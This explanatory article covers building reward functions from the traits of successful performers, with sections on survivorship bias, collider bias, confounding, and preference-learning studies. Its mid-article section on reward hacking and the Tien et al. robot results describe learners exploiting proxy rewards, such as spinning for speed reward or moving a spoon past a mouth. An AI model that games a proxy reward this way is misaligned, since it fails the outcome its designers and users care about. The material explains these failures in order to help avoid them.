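# Building reward functions from the observed traits of successful performers

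## What does it mean to reward the traits of successful performers?

A trait-based reward is a scoring rule that rewards a learner for resembling those who have succeeded. A designer studies winning football teams, profitable firms or strong game-playing programs, notes what they have in common, and trains another person, group or program to show the same traits. Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. A sales manager who pays staff a bonus for making as many calls as the top seller is also using a trait-based reward.

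Rewarding the traits of successful performers sometimes works. AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached the top human league in the video game StarCraft II, earned extra reward in training for following the build orders of strong human players. The practice also fails, but the failures are regular enough that a designer can predict many of them.

An anecdote from computer chess, told here as an illustration and not as history, shows how. Some programmers give a learning program a large collection of grandmaster games so it can work out what wins. In its first real game, the program gives away its queen, the strongest piece on the board, and soon loses. Grandmasters hardly ever give up a queen, and when they do, they have usually calculated that it wins. The program learns to sacrifice its queen because queen sacrifices and victories go together in their games.

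*Learning To Play the Game of Chess*, by Thrun, describes a milder case that did happen. NeuroChess, a program from the mid-1990s, learned to judge positions partly from grandmaster games. In a game Thrun prints in full, it brought its queen out on move two and moved it to the middle of the board on move three, where enemy pieces can attack it repeatedly. Thrun attributes this habit to the grandmaster games. Grandmasters usually put a queen in the centre only when it is safe there, so a central queen is associated with winning in their games, and the program came to rate a central queen as good in itself. The effect disappeared when the program played more games against itself, though training then took drastically longer. NeuroChess still won the printed game, on move 67. Thrun also suggests that its openings were poor because what the program learns from a game's result reaches the first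 moves last.

### The four steps

Performers are the people, teams, firms or programs whose behaviour the designer observes, such as the grandmasters in the chess example. The outcome is the success the designer cares about, here winning the game. A trait is any measurable feature of a performer or its behaviour, such as the square the queen stands on or how often a player gives the queen up. The learner has a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as a move in each chess position. A reward function scores the learner's behaviour, and training adjusts the policy to make the total score as large as possible. A trait-based reward uses traits as proxies, which are measured quantities that stand in for the outcome.

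The designer begins by choosing the successful. Suppose that means 10,000 grandmaster games, half of them draws, so that a player wins one time in four. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The next step is to list the traits that winners share. In 100 of the games, one side gives up its queen, and that side wins 90 of them. The usual success rate is 25 percent, so giving up the queen looks like a discovery and goes on the list. Winners also tend to control the centre of the board, so that goes on the list too.

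A list of a performer's traits can contain only what observers noticed, and observers get things wrong. Athenarium's *Lessons from the Grandmaster*, a set of notes on Garry Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* (2017), retells a story about Mikhail Tal, a world champion famous for his attacks. A newspaper reported that Tal had thought for 40 minutes and then made an accurately calculated knight sacrifice. Tal said that there were too many variations to calculate and that the sacrifice was pure intuition. Anyone compiling the traits of great attackers from newspapers would have listed "long calculation". Kasparov adds that even legendary matches are full of mistakes, so a list drawn from winners will include some of their errors.

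Then the designer weights the traits and adds them up:

R = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Each f measures one trait, and each w is the number of points the designer gives for it. For example, a queen sacrifice might earn 5 points because it was strongly correlated with winning, and each move spent controlling the centre might earn 0.1.

The last step is to train a learner to maximise the sum, which has no term for winning the game. A policy that plays sound chess, holds the centre for 40 moves and wins scores 4 points. One that throws away its queen on move three, holds the centre for 20 moves and gets checkmated scores 7, so training favours it over the first. A policy that holds the centre for 40 moves and then throws away its queen in a winning position scores 9.

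### Why not just reward winning?

Outcomes are often rare, late, noisy or hard to measure, and chess has all of these problems to some degree. This is why a designer might reward queen sacrifices instead of wins, even though doing so seems perverse.

NeuroChess did learn from results, but Thrun's account shows how weak that signal was. The final board of a game counted as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. For every earlier board, the target was 0.98 times the program's own current rating of the board one full move later, so the result affected the ratings of earlier boards only gradually, over many rounds of training. Over 67 moves, the discount alone shrinks a win to about 0.26 by the opening position, even if every rating in between is perfect. A worse problem was that a function that rates every position at zero meets these targets everywhere except on the final boards of won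 or lost games. To steer the program away from that solution, Thrun made it learn twenty times faster from final boards than from others.

Game results are also noisy. About half of professional games end in draws, according to Athenarium. Suppose that a change to a program raises its average score from 50 to 52 percent, counting a draw as half a win. With that many draws, the score of a single game has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the designer needs roughly 1,250 games before the improvement is two standard errors above zero. By contrast, the designer can easily read the queen's position after every move.

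Chess also shows that a designer can sometimes do without traits. In *A Self Learning Evolutionary Chess Program*, Fogel, Hays and colleagues dispute the old belief that "win, lose, or draw" is too little information to learn from. They let versions of a program compete and judged each one only by its total points over a series of games, with no feedback on which moves or even which games had gone well. The resulting program achieved a rating comparable to a grandmaster's. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest chess program, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none (*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, 2020).

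Both programs could play as many games as their makers had computing power for. A football club plays only a few dozen league matches a season, and a company cannot replay last year with a different sales force. Rewarding traits remains appealing when outcomes come that slowly, even though AlphaZero did well without it.

### Three places where it can break

The queen story contains three separate mistakes, and a designer can make any one of them without the others.

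One problem is the choice of whom to study. Grandmaster games contain very few bad queen sacrifices, because players who make them do not become grandmasters. If the sample also included a few thousand beginners' games, in which people often lose their queens and then the game, the 90 percent success rate would fall sharply. This is probably also why self-play cured NeuroChess. A mediocre program playing itself will put its queen in the centre at the wrong moment and lose by it, which supplies the cases missing from the grandmasters' games. The same gap appears well outside chess. Athenarium attributes to Kasparov a desire for new challenges, a disdain for losing, and hard work and discipline. All three may well have mattered, but many players who never came near a title presumably had them too, and people don't write about those players' habits.

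Another mistake is to treat a trait as a cause of success when it only accompanies success. In the grandmasters' games, the player both sacrifices and wins because they have seen a win on the board. A learner rewarded for sacrificing learns to sacrifice without learning to see the win. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), a study of what grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero, includes a game in which AlphaZero gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by ordinary principles, and then continued developing its pieces. Four moves earlier, it had prepared for this by moving a bishop to g5, which provoked a black pawn into advancing, and then bringing the bishop back to e3. If the bishop had gone straight to e3, Black would not have had the weakness that made the sacrifice feasible, but a reward for giving up the queen gives no credit for the move to g5.

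Some traits do cause success, at least mostly. The simplest chess programs judge a position by counting material, with a bishop worth about three pawns. Winners tend to have more material than losers, and the extra material helps them win. Athenarium calls the valuation a useful rule of thumb that does not hold in every position. Rules like it served chess programs well for decades, partly because the programs also searched several moves ahead and so caught many of the exceptions.

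Even a trait that helps performers can become harmful when a learner is optimised for it. The designer bases the weights on what performers did in particular amounts and situations, but training pushes the learner towards whatever earns reward, without confining it to those amounts or situations. In the invented example, grandmasters sacrifice a queen once in a hundred games, but a learner that gets 5 points for each sacrifice will do it in every game. Rewarding material leads to a less absurd form of the same problem, in which a learner rewarded only for capturing pieces will take pawns while the opponent closes in on its king. Researchers call this reward hacking, meaning that a learner scores well on the proxy while doing badly on the outcome. It can happen even when the data are good and the designer understands the causes, as long as the proxy differs from the outcome somewhere and the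 learner searches hard enough to find where.

### Copying the moves, or working out the goal

Rewarding traits is one of several ways to learn from experts, and it discards more of what they did than the main alternatives do. Imitation learning, for example, trains a policy to act as experts did in recorded demonstrations. A chess policy trained this way plays the move a grandmaster would most likely play in the current position. It would rarely give up its queen, because grandmasters rarely do, and when it did, the position would usually resemble one in which a grandmaster had done so. A trait-based reward would give the sacrifice the same value whatever the position.

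Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses an expert's behaviour to infer the reward function the expert seems to pursue. From enough games, it might infer that grandmasters play for checkmate and will sacrifice any amount of material to get it. A learner with that goal has a reason to give up the queen when doing so forces mate and to keep it otherwise.

NeuroChess also used expert games in a way much closer to imitation. Before the program learned to judge positions, Thrun trained a separate network on 120,000 expert games to predict the board one full move later, but not who was winning. He used this network to work out which features of a position affected what came next, and so which ones the evaluation should focus on. Over the first 500 test games against GNU-Chess, a publicly available program that researchers used as a benchmark, the version with the predictor won 13 and the version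 without it won 35. By 2,400 games, the version with the predictor was ahead by 316 wins to 239. It had still won only about 13 percent of its games, and it continued to play very poor openings. But expert games helped NeuroChess when it used them to learn how play unfolds, whereas they misled it about the queen because there it learned only that a feature and a win tended to occur together.

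## How does studying only the winners distort the list of traits?

The bad queen moves missing from grandmasters' games are an example of survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from seeing only those who lasted or won. The best-known illustration is a story about Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University whose research group advised the American military during the Second World War. Bombers could carry only a little armour, and officers planned to put it where returning planes had the most bullet holes. Wald told them to protect the parts with the fewest holes, because planes hit there had not returned.

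In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman finds a "solid germ of truth" in the story but very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's technical memoranda do exist, and the Center for Naval Analyses reprinted them in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

According to a reader's comment on the blog post *selection bias and bombers* (2008), Wald's reasoning about the planes nobody could inspect relied on the assumption that bullets struck every part of a plane about equally often. This is plausible if a gunner's typical error was larger than the plane. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 bombers are hit in the engine and 60 of them crash, while 100 are hit in the fuselage and 5 crash. Mechanics would count 40 engine holes and 95 fuselage holes on the bombers that return. Anyone who knows the hits were even can infer that the missing engine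 holes are on bombers that crashed. But a simple list of the returning bombers' traits would have "holes in the fuselage" near the top, as if they helped a plane survive.

### When the failures disappear

In *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, Denrell (2003) points out that the companies we can observe today are those left after a large fraction have failed, and that business books and the press concentrate on the most successful of these. He shows that a risky practice can look good among survivors even if it has no effect on average performance in the whole population.

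Suppose that 1,000 performers start out and half of them take a risk. The risk pays 10 with probability 0.2. Otherwise it costs 5 and puts the performer out of business. The other half play safe, and get 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. On average, this happens:

| | Took the risk | Played safe |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 500 | 500 |
| Won 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Got nothing and stayed | 0 | 450 |
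| Lost 5 and disappeared | 400 | 0 |
| Average result, everyone | −2 | +1 |
| Average result, survivors only | +10 | +1 |

Taking the risk is a bad idea on average, but 100 of the 150 winners took it, so "takes risks" goes on the list of traits. Comparing the winners with less successful performers makes the risk look even better if the designer can find only those who are still around, because every surviving risk-taker is a winner, compared with one in ten of the survivors who played safe. The same distortion occurs when a programmer trains a model only on its successful runs.

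If the designer then rewards the trait and all 1,000 learners adopt it, about 200 will win and 800 will go out of business, for a total of −2,000. If they all played safe, the total would be +1,000.

Denrell describes a case in which the practice makes no difference on average. The example matches that case if the loss from failure is 1.25 instead of 5, because both strategies then average +1 across everyone who started. Among survivors, the risk-takers still average 10 and the others 1.

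Studying only the winners is not wholly misleading, since risk-takers in the example are twice as likely to win. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) describes when someone can learn from successes alone. If a trait is more common in a representative sample of successes than in the whole population, then people with the trait are more likely to succeed than those without it. Here two thirds of the winners took the risk, against half of the population. The overall success rate is 15 percent, so the rate among risk-takers is 15 × (2/3) ÷ (1/2) = 20 percent. An investor who can afford many small losses and cares mainly about the number of big wins might reasonably want the trait. But the calculation requires knowing how common the trait was among everyone who started, which a study of winners alone doesn't show. It also gives only the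 chance of winning, not how much the losers lost.

Denrell expects the same bias to make other practices look better than they are, such as putting all of a firm's resources into one project or using unreliable methods. These practices make results vary more, so more firms end up at the very top and more go out of business.

The top performers are sometimes not the most skilled. Denrell summarises a 2012 paper he wrote with Liu about settings in which success makes further success more likely. For example, a restaurant that is full in its first month attracts passers-by because it is full. In such settings, an extreme result is stronger evidence of early luck that compounded than of exceptional skill. A designer who studies only the top few restaurants may therefore be copying owners who are less skilled than those ranked just below them.

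Even so, studying failure has not become popular. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004), when Denrell asked some experts on "best practices" whether they had also studied failures, they replied, "we haven't looked at failures, but that's because we're interested in success".

### Why winners' strengths seem to trade off

Leaving out failures can also distort how traits appear to relate to each other. When two causes share an effect, called a collider, selecting cases by the value of that effect usually creates a correlation between the causes, even if they are independent. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a philosophical paper about correlations in quantum physics, classes survivorship bias as a type of this collider bias, with survival as the shared effect.

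Getting into the NBA, the top American basketball league, depends on both height and skill. A short player needs exceptional skill to get in, but a very tall player can get in with somewhat less. Within the league, short players will therefore tend to be more skilled than tall ones, even if height and skill are unrelated in the population and both help a team win.

In a simple case, the size of the effect is easy to work out. Let X and Y be two independent causes of success, such as height and skill, each following a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). Success is their sum, S = X + Y, and the designer studies only the people with the highest S. Let D = X − Y be the difference between the two causes. S and D each have variance 2 and are independent of each other, so selecting on S leaves the distribution of D as it was. Selection does reduce the variance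 of S, because everyone selected has a similarly high total. If d is the fraction of that variance lost, then among the selected:

Var(S) = 2(1 − d) and Var(D) = 2

Since X = (S + D)/2 and Y = (S − D)/2, it follows that:

Cov(X, Y) = [Var(S) − Var(D)]/4 = −d/2

Var(X) = Var(Y) = [Var(S) + Var(D)]/4 = 1 − d/2

Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation:

Corr(X, Y) = −d/(2 − d)

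If S is normally distributed, d = m(m − c), where c is the cut-off and m is the average S of everyone above it, both in standard deviations from the mean of S. For the top 10 percent, c is 1.282 and m is 1.755, so d is 0.83 and the correlation is −0.71. For the top 1 percent, d is 0.90 and the correlation is −0.82. Even for the whole top half, the correlation is −0.47.

In the model, height contributes exactly as much to success as skill does. But a designer who found a correlation of −0.82 between height and skill might conclude that height hinders skill and give height a negative weight in the reward function.

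Selection also weakens the correlation between each trait and success, an effect statisticians call range restriction. In the whole population, the correlation between X and S is 0.71. Among the selected it is √[(1 − d)/(2 − d)], which comes to 0.38 in the top 10 percent and 0.30 in the top 1 percent. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* treats this as a threat to research on expertise, since a trait can matter a lot for becoming an expert yet barely distinguish one expert from another. Nearly everyone in the NBA is tall, so height accounts for little of the difference between its good and very good players.

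The designer would do better to compare the winners with everyone who tried, because the distortion comes from comparing winners with one another. In the model, the top 1 percent average 1.88 standard deviations above the population mean on both X and Y, so both traits stand out with the right sign.

### Do future champions start out slowly?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compares the best performers with the nearly best. The review combines 19 datasets covering 34,839 adult top performers in sport, science, classical music, chess and other fields.

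Güllich and colleagues found that outstanding young performers and outstanding adults are mostly different people. In sport, 82 percent of international-level juniors never reach that level as seniors, and 72 percent of international-level seniors had not reached it as juniors. The researchers combine such figures and conclude that nearly 90 percent of the two groups are different people. They report similar figures for the world's top ten chess players under 14 and the later adult top ten, and for top students at school and at university.

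The combined figure is the percentage of people elite at either age who were not elite at both. This makes the overlap look smaller than a reader might expect. If half of elite juniors became elite seniors, and half of elite seniors had been elite juniors, 67 percent of the combined group would be classed as different people.

Elite juniors are also very rare. Güllich and colleagues report that the odds of reaching an international senior championship are 49 times as high for athletes who competed at a junior one. In an invented example that fits their percentages, 180 of 1,000 junior internationals reach the senior level, as do 463 of 103,000 other young athletes. Most senior internationals come from the larger group, even though each junior international was about 40 times as likely to become one. In a post carried by the website Bubbles, Alex Dimakis calls the argument from small overlap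 a base-rate fallacy, but notes that the paper acknowledges the higher odds.

Among adults at the very top, those who reached the highest peaks had tended to do worse when young than the others. Chess players who ranked in the world's top three at some point between 2015 and 2024 peaked, on average, 48 rating points above players who ranked fourth to tenth, but had been 62 points below them at age 14. Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had less citation impact early in their careers than nominees who never won. World-class athletes had performed worse as teenagers than athletes who only reached national class.

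World-class adult athletes had practised their main sport less than national-class athletes had, and other sports more, averaging two other sports over nine years of childhood and adolescence. Among juniors, by contrast, the better performers had specialised more. Opera composers resemble the adult athletes. An opera tended to be less successful the more its composer had already written in the same genre, and more successful the more the composer had written across all genres.

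Güllich and colleagues offer three explanations. People who try several disciplines may be more likely to find the one that suits them best (the search-and-match hypothesis). Varied practice may also make people better at learning, by exposing them to different tasks and teaching methods and helping them discover what works for them (the enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis). Young people who do not specialise too early may be less likely to burn out, develop overuse injuries or get stuck in a discipline they no longer enjoy (the limited-risks hypothesis).

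They also say that top early performance is not a sensible criterion for admission to elite programmes. Better signs of long-term potential, they say, are early results that are above average but not at the top, considerable but not excessive practice in the main discipline, and considerable practice in others. An academy that scored applicants this way would be using the traits of successful performers as a selection rule, and a child whose parents knew the rule would have a reason to avoid top results early on.

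With the invented numbers above, an academy that gave 1,000 places to junior internationals would admit 180 future senior internationals. If it filled the places at random from the other young athletes, it would admit four or five. Other indicators could improve on a random draw, but they would have to raise the success rate about fortyfold to match early results.

### Did selection produce the slow starters?

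Critics objected to the study within days. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* (2025) asked whether the researchers were conditioning on a collider, and remarked that short players seem to do well in today's NBA. Michel Nivard argued this at more length in a preprint, *Negative associations between early and adult performance arise from collider selection bias*. *Selektions bias* (2025), on the Danish blog Punditokraterne, quotes a passage in which Nivard says that early and adult performance are positively related in the population and that "conditioning on elite status reverses the association".

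A reader's comment on The Common Reader explains how poor starts and high peaks could go together in an elite sample, even though a good start helps in the population. If entry into the sample depends on both early and adult performance, anyone who got in despite a poor start must have been excellent as an adult, while someone with a brilliant start could get in with a more moderate adult career.

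The objection depends on how people entered the sample. Suppose early and adult performance are both normally distributed and have a correlation of 0.5 in the whole population. If researchers select the top 1 percent by the sum of the two, the correlation among those selected is −0.55. If they select the top 1 percent by adult performance alone, the correlation falls to +0.18, and selecting this way cannot make it negative.

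This is a difficulty for the critics, because Güllich and colleagues mostly chose people for what they achieved as adults. The chess players, for example, qualified by being in the adult top ten, whatever their rating had been at 14. Güllich and colleagues consider two other statistical explanations, range restriction and regression to the mean (the tendency of extreme scores to be followed by less extreme ones). They reject both because neither would produce a negative association, but a collider can produce one, so this reasoning does not rule it out. They do not discuss the collider objection in their article and do not appear to have answered it since.

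Early performance could still have influenced who was there to be chosen. Olympic talent programmes replace 36 percent of their athletes every year, according to the title of *Annual Athlete Turnover of 36% in Olympic Talent Promotion Programs*. Suppose a programme keeps only teenagers who already have excellent results or show unusual promise. Some with excellent results will become only national-class adults. Teenagers with mediocre results and the same adult potential will have lost their places and perhaps left the sport, so few will be in the national-class group. That group would then contain too many early stars, and the world-class group would look like slow starters by comparison. Something similar could happen with the Nobel nominees if committees and nominators respond to a whole career, including early papers. Whether either effect is large enough to reverse the correlation is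 an empirical question.

The same meta-analysis suggests how early success could be a poor guide even without a collider. Programmes that select the best young athletes favour those who reached puberty early or were born early in their age year. The advantages this gives them, such as being a head taller than other 13-year-olds, fade or even reverse by adulthood.

The chess result has a simpler weakness: it compares 15 players with nine. Güllich and colleagues measure early progress by the age at which players became grandmasters, and report that those who reached the top three progressed more slowly than the others by 0.56 standard deviations. With so few players, the standard error is about 0.43, so the chess difference, taken alone, could easily be due to chance. The athletics samples are much larger and show the same pattern, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern as a whole.

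*Studying the Best Can Mislead*, a 2026 preprint, shows that selection alone can make traits that help early in development seem less important, or even harmful, among world-class adults. Researchers have often found this pattern and usually inferred that the route to excellence changes near the top. Selection can produce it because outstanding performance is rare, has many causes and is open to people with different mixtures of strengths. The evidence comes from simulations and from data that follow chess players and athletes over time. The results depend strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define "elite". Studying only those who succeed can also make a weak positive effect and a weak negative one look the same. If that is right, a designer who estimates a small weight from elite performers cannot rely even on its sign.

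Güllich and colleagues have good evidence that many great adult performers were not great children. They have much weaker evidence that delaying specialisation would make a given child better. Even without selection effects, that evidence would be weak, because children who play three sports may differ from other children in other ways. Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026), a guide for parents and coaches, warns that a negative correlation in an elite-only sample does not support the slogan "Early success hurts you". It still recommends that most young athletes try several sports, partly because world-class adults did. There may be good reasons for that advice, such as avoiding injuries and keeping sport enjoyable, but they do not depend on how champions grew up.

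### Do people allow for the missing failures?

A designer who knows about survivorship bias might hope to look at success stories and give them less weight. Lifchits and colleagues tested whether people can do this. They were concerned with books such as *Good to Great* (2001), which examined 11 outstanding companies and identified seven characteristics they shared.

Books about winners leave out failures, and their writers can also choose which trait to write about and which successes to include. Lifchits and colleagues illustrate the combined effect with a small invented population. Four of the five successes in a story share a feature, which makes the feature seem to lead to success. But only six of the population's 17 successes have it, and it is more common among the failures. The story is misleading even though every statement about the five is true. A real example is the claim that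 an extraordinarily high number of successful entrepreneurs are dyslexic, which rests on one survey with a 7 percent response rate.

Lifchits and colleagues asked 1,650 people, recruited online, to bet on which of two unnamed founders was more likely to create a "unicorn", a start-up worth more than a billion dollars. One founder had graduated from college and the other had dropped out. Participants could win a dollar if the founder they chose succeeded. Before betting, one group saw five unicorns whose founders had graduated, another saw five whose founders had dropped out, and a control group saw no examples.

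Both lists contained the same five companies. Of Spotify's founders, for example, Martin Lorentzon graduated and Daniel Ek dropped out, so the experimenters could put the company on either list by changing the founder's name. They told participants that there were plenty of examples on the other side, and asked questions to check that they understood how one-sided the list was. They also explained that the founders in the bet would come from a representative database. The main analysis covers only the 1,317 people who answered all of these questions correctly.

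Eighty-seven percent of the people who had seen graduates bet on the graduate, compared with 32 percent of those who had seen dropouts and 47 percent of the control group. The choice of five examples therefore made a difference of 55 percentage points, even though people had just confirmed that the examples were hand-picked.

The control group was almost evenly divided, so a slight change of opinion might have tipped many people's bets, and Lifchits and colleagues acknowledge that a forced choice may exaggerate the effect. But 85 percent of the participants who had seen graduates, and 78 percent of those who had seen dropouts, said they were at least fairly confident in their bets. The experiment may also understate the influence of real success stories, which are vivid and seldom come with a test of whether the reader has understood the bias.

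Many participants supplied a reason why education should matter to a start-up, though the experimenters had given none. Some who had seen graduates wrote that finishing a degree takes persistence, while some who had seen dropouts wrote that dropouts are more creative.

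## Does a trait cause success or only accompany it?

A designer can avoid these distortions by studying everyone who tried, including those who failed. But even if this shows that dropouts found more unicorns than graduates do, dropping out may not help a start-up succeed. Perhaps founders leave college because they already have a promising company.

An arrow in a causal diagram means that changing the thing at its tail would change the thing at its head. Even in a perfect sample, any of these diagrams could lie behind a correlation between a trait and success:

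| Diagram | Example | If the designer rewards the trait |
|---|---|---|
| trait → success | A chess player with extra material finds it easier to win | The learner wins more |
| success → trait | A champion gives many interviews | The learner gives interviews and wins no more |
| trait ← skill → success | A skilled surgeon works fast and has few complications | The learner hurries |
| trait → success ← another trait | Giving up the queen wins if the player has seen the mate that follows | The learner gives up its queen, mate or no mate |

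Statisticians call it reverse causation when success produces the trait, and confounding when a common cause, such as skill, produces both. The last diagram is incomplete because two arrows into success don't show whether the causes work separately or only together. Several diagrams can also apply at once. For example, working fast may help a patient a little by shortening the time under anaesthetic, and still be mostly a sign of skill.

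### Seeing and doing

An intervention sets a trait from outside, overriding whatever would normally determine it. P(success | trait) is the success rate among performers who have the trait. P(success | do(trait)) is what the success rate would be if someone gave everybody the trait. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, call these "seeing" and "doing", and give the example of a driver who wonders whether braking hard will avoid an accident. Traffic records would be a poor guide because people brake hard when a crash is close, so the records would show many crashes just after hard braking.

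In a hypothetical hospital, half the surgeons are skilled. Of the skilled surgeons, 80 percent work fast, compared with 20 percent of the others. Skilled surgeons succeed in 90 percent of their operations and the others in 50 percent, regardless of speed. Fast surgeons therefore succeed 82 percent of the time and slow ones 58 percent, so speed would probably appear on a list of successful surgeons' traits. But if the hospital made all its surgeons work fast, its overall success rate would stay at 70 percent.

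When skill is the only confounder, the two quantities differ in a single term:

P(success | trait) = Σ P(success | trait, skill) · P(skill | trait)

P(success | do(trait)) = Σ P(success | trait, skill) · P(skill)

Each sum runs over the levels of skill. The observational sum weights each level by how common it is among people with the trait. Fast surgeons, for example, are mostly skilled, so the high levels get most of the weight. Intervening on the trait doesn't change anyone's skill, so the interventional sum weights each level by how common it is in the whole population.

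A trait-based reward relies on the second quantity, but the designer has usually estimated the first.

### The linear case

The same thing happens with traits that vary by degree. Suppose that

outcome = a·skill + b·trait + noise

trait = c·skill + noise

where the two noise terms are independent of skill and of each other. Here b is what the designer wants to know, the amount by which the outcome rises when someone raises the trait by one unit and leaves skill alone. A designer who plots outcome against trait and draws the best straight line gets the slope Cov(trait, outcome)/Var(trait). Substituting the first equation gives

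Cov(trait, outcome) = a·Cov(trait, skill) + b·Var(trait)

The second equation gives Cov(trait, skill) = c·Var(skill), so

observed slope = b + a·c·Var(skill)/Var(trait)

The extra term is the confounding. Let a = c = 1 and b = 0, and let skill and both noise terms have variance 1. The trait and the outcome then each have variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The slope and correlation are both 0.5, which most people studying success would consider a strong result, yet raising the trait would not improve the outcome. If b were −0.3, the observed slope would still be +0.2, and a designer who rewarded the trait would be rewarding learners for making their own outcomes worse.

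More data of the same kind cannot show whether the trait causes the outcome. The figures above would be the same if the trait caused the outcome (outcome = 0.5·trait + noise) or if the outcome caused the trait (trait = 0.5·outcome + noise), provided that the noise is normally distributed with variance 1.5. All three models imply the same joint distribution of trait and outcome, so they predict equally well, including on new cases held back for testing. They differ only in what they predict when someone changes the trait. Raising it by one unit adds 0.5 to the outcome in the model where the trait is the cause, and nothing in the other two.

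Choosing traits by how well they predict success can favour effects of success over its causes. For example, holding up the trophy predicts having won the final better than any fact about a team's training.

The usual remedy is to compare performers of equal skill. In the linear case, including skill in the regression recovers b exactly. But designers seldom observe skill itself. If they adjust for a test score that equals skill plus noise of variance 1, the false slope falls only from 0.5 to 0.33.

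Adjusting for the wrong variable can do more harm than not adjusting at all. Suppose that careful planning helps patients because it prevents errors during surgery. A designer who compares only surgeons with equal numbers of errors will conclude that planning is useless, because the comparison removes the benefit of making fewer errors. Adjusting for a common effect, such as a promotion that depends on both the trait and the outcome, creates the same kind of false correlation as studying only NBA players. Adjusting for every available variable is therefore unsafe. The designer needs to know roughly which variables affect which others, and this generally can't be determined from the data alone.

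A randomised experiment avoids most of this. If a coin flip determines who gets the trait, skill cannot influence the assignment, so the covariance between skill and the trait is zero and the observed slope is b.

Chance events can sometimes separate a trait from success, as an experiment would. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a small test world in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In runs where the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water accompanies success, so a program that learns a reward from those runs may reward calm water. An agent can earn that reward by standing still anywhere. In one version, obstacles appear at random and sometimes stop the agent away from the goal, which produces cases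 of calm water without success.

Chen and colleagues also had their program choose the runs it would learn most from comparing. On a task with a strip of lava to cross, this raised the average true return from 8.7 to 17.7. Every method did badly on a task that involved finding a door.

### Rewards that predict well and train badly

In preference learning, a program is given pairs of recorded runs, each pair labeled with which run is better, and fits a reward function that gives the better run the higher total reward. The function is in effect an automatically compiled list of the traits of good runs. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested whether such functions are suitable for training on three simulated robot tasks: reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's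 arm.

Tien and colleagues had a true reward function for each task, which they used to train an expert policy. They then recorded runs in which the expert took random actions anywhere from none to all of the time, so the data contained plenty of failures. They used the true reward to label 52,326 pairs and fitted a new reward function to those labels. Finally, they trained a policy on the fitted reward and compared it with one trained on the true reward.

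| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen pairs ranked correctly | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward: policy trained on learned reward | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward: policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward: policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
| True reward: policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
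| Success rate: policy trained on learned reward | 10% | 60% | 1% |
| Success rate: policy trained on true reward | 83% | 99% | 97% |

Training worked as intended, in that the learned functions ranked nearly all unseen pairs correctly. But the learned reward was wrong, because each function scored the bad policy higher than the good one.

The reaching robot folded its arm and spun. In the recorded runs, fast-moving joints correlated slightly with high reward, so the learned function gave a small reward for speed, and the robot earned more of it by spinning far faster than it ever had in the data. Joint speed was one of several distractor features, inputs that play no part in the true reward. Performance improved almost linearly as Tien and colleagues removed distractors. Accuracy on held-out pairs improved only slightly, so it was a poor indicator of how much the distractors hurt performance.

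Removing distractors did not fix the feeding robot, because its main mistake involved a feature that does matter. The robot's goal depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front, where the distance and the signed difference in position shrink together. The program learned to reward lowering the signed difference, which keeps falling as the spoon goes past the mouth and behind the person's head. This is as much a gap in the data as a confusion about causes, since a few runs behind the head would have shown that distance and signed difference are not the same.

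Leaving out a real cause also led to failure. When the feeding program could not observe the food, it learned to bring the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4 percent of the time, while a policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations succeeded 99 percent of the time. The scratching task failed even without distractors and with every relevant measurement available. It improved drastically once the inputs included an indicator of whether the robot had scratched, which is nearly the same as including the outcome itself.

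Tien and colleagues used small networks and a fixed set of recordings, and more data sometimes helped. With 780 pairs, the feeding robot succeeded only 6 percent of the time. In a simulated running task, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true one given enough pairs. A designer looking only at predictive accuracy could not have distinguished these cases. In some of their tests with noisy labels, a reward function with 99.5 percent accuracy trained a worse policy than one with 98.5 percent.

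### Paying people for a trait

People respond to rewards too, and they can choose how. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) gives the example of a software company that screens applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants find out and contribute more. The company's rule improves their ability if contributing makes people better engineers, but if good engineers simply tend to contribute, it only increases the number of contributions.

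Miller and colleagues define the improvement from a rule as people's average quality after they respond to it minus their average quality before. They call a rule an incentive to improve if this number is positive, and an incentive to game otherwise. Much earlier research assumed a function that turns a person's features into their true quality. Miller and colleagues point out that this assumes the strongest possible causal model, in which the features cause quality and nothing else does.

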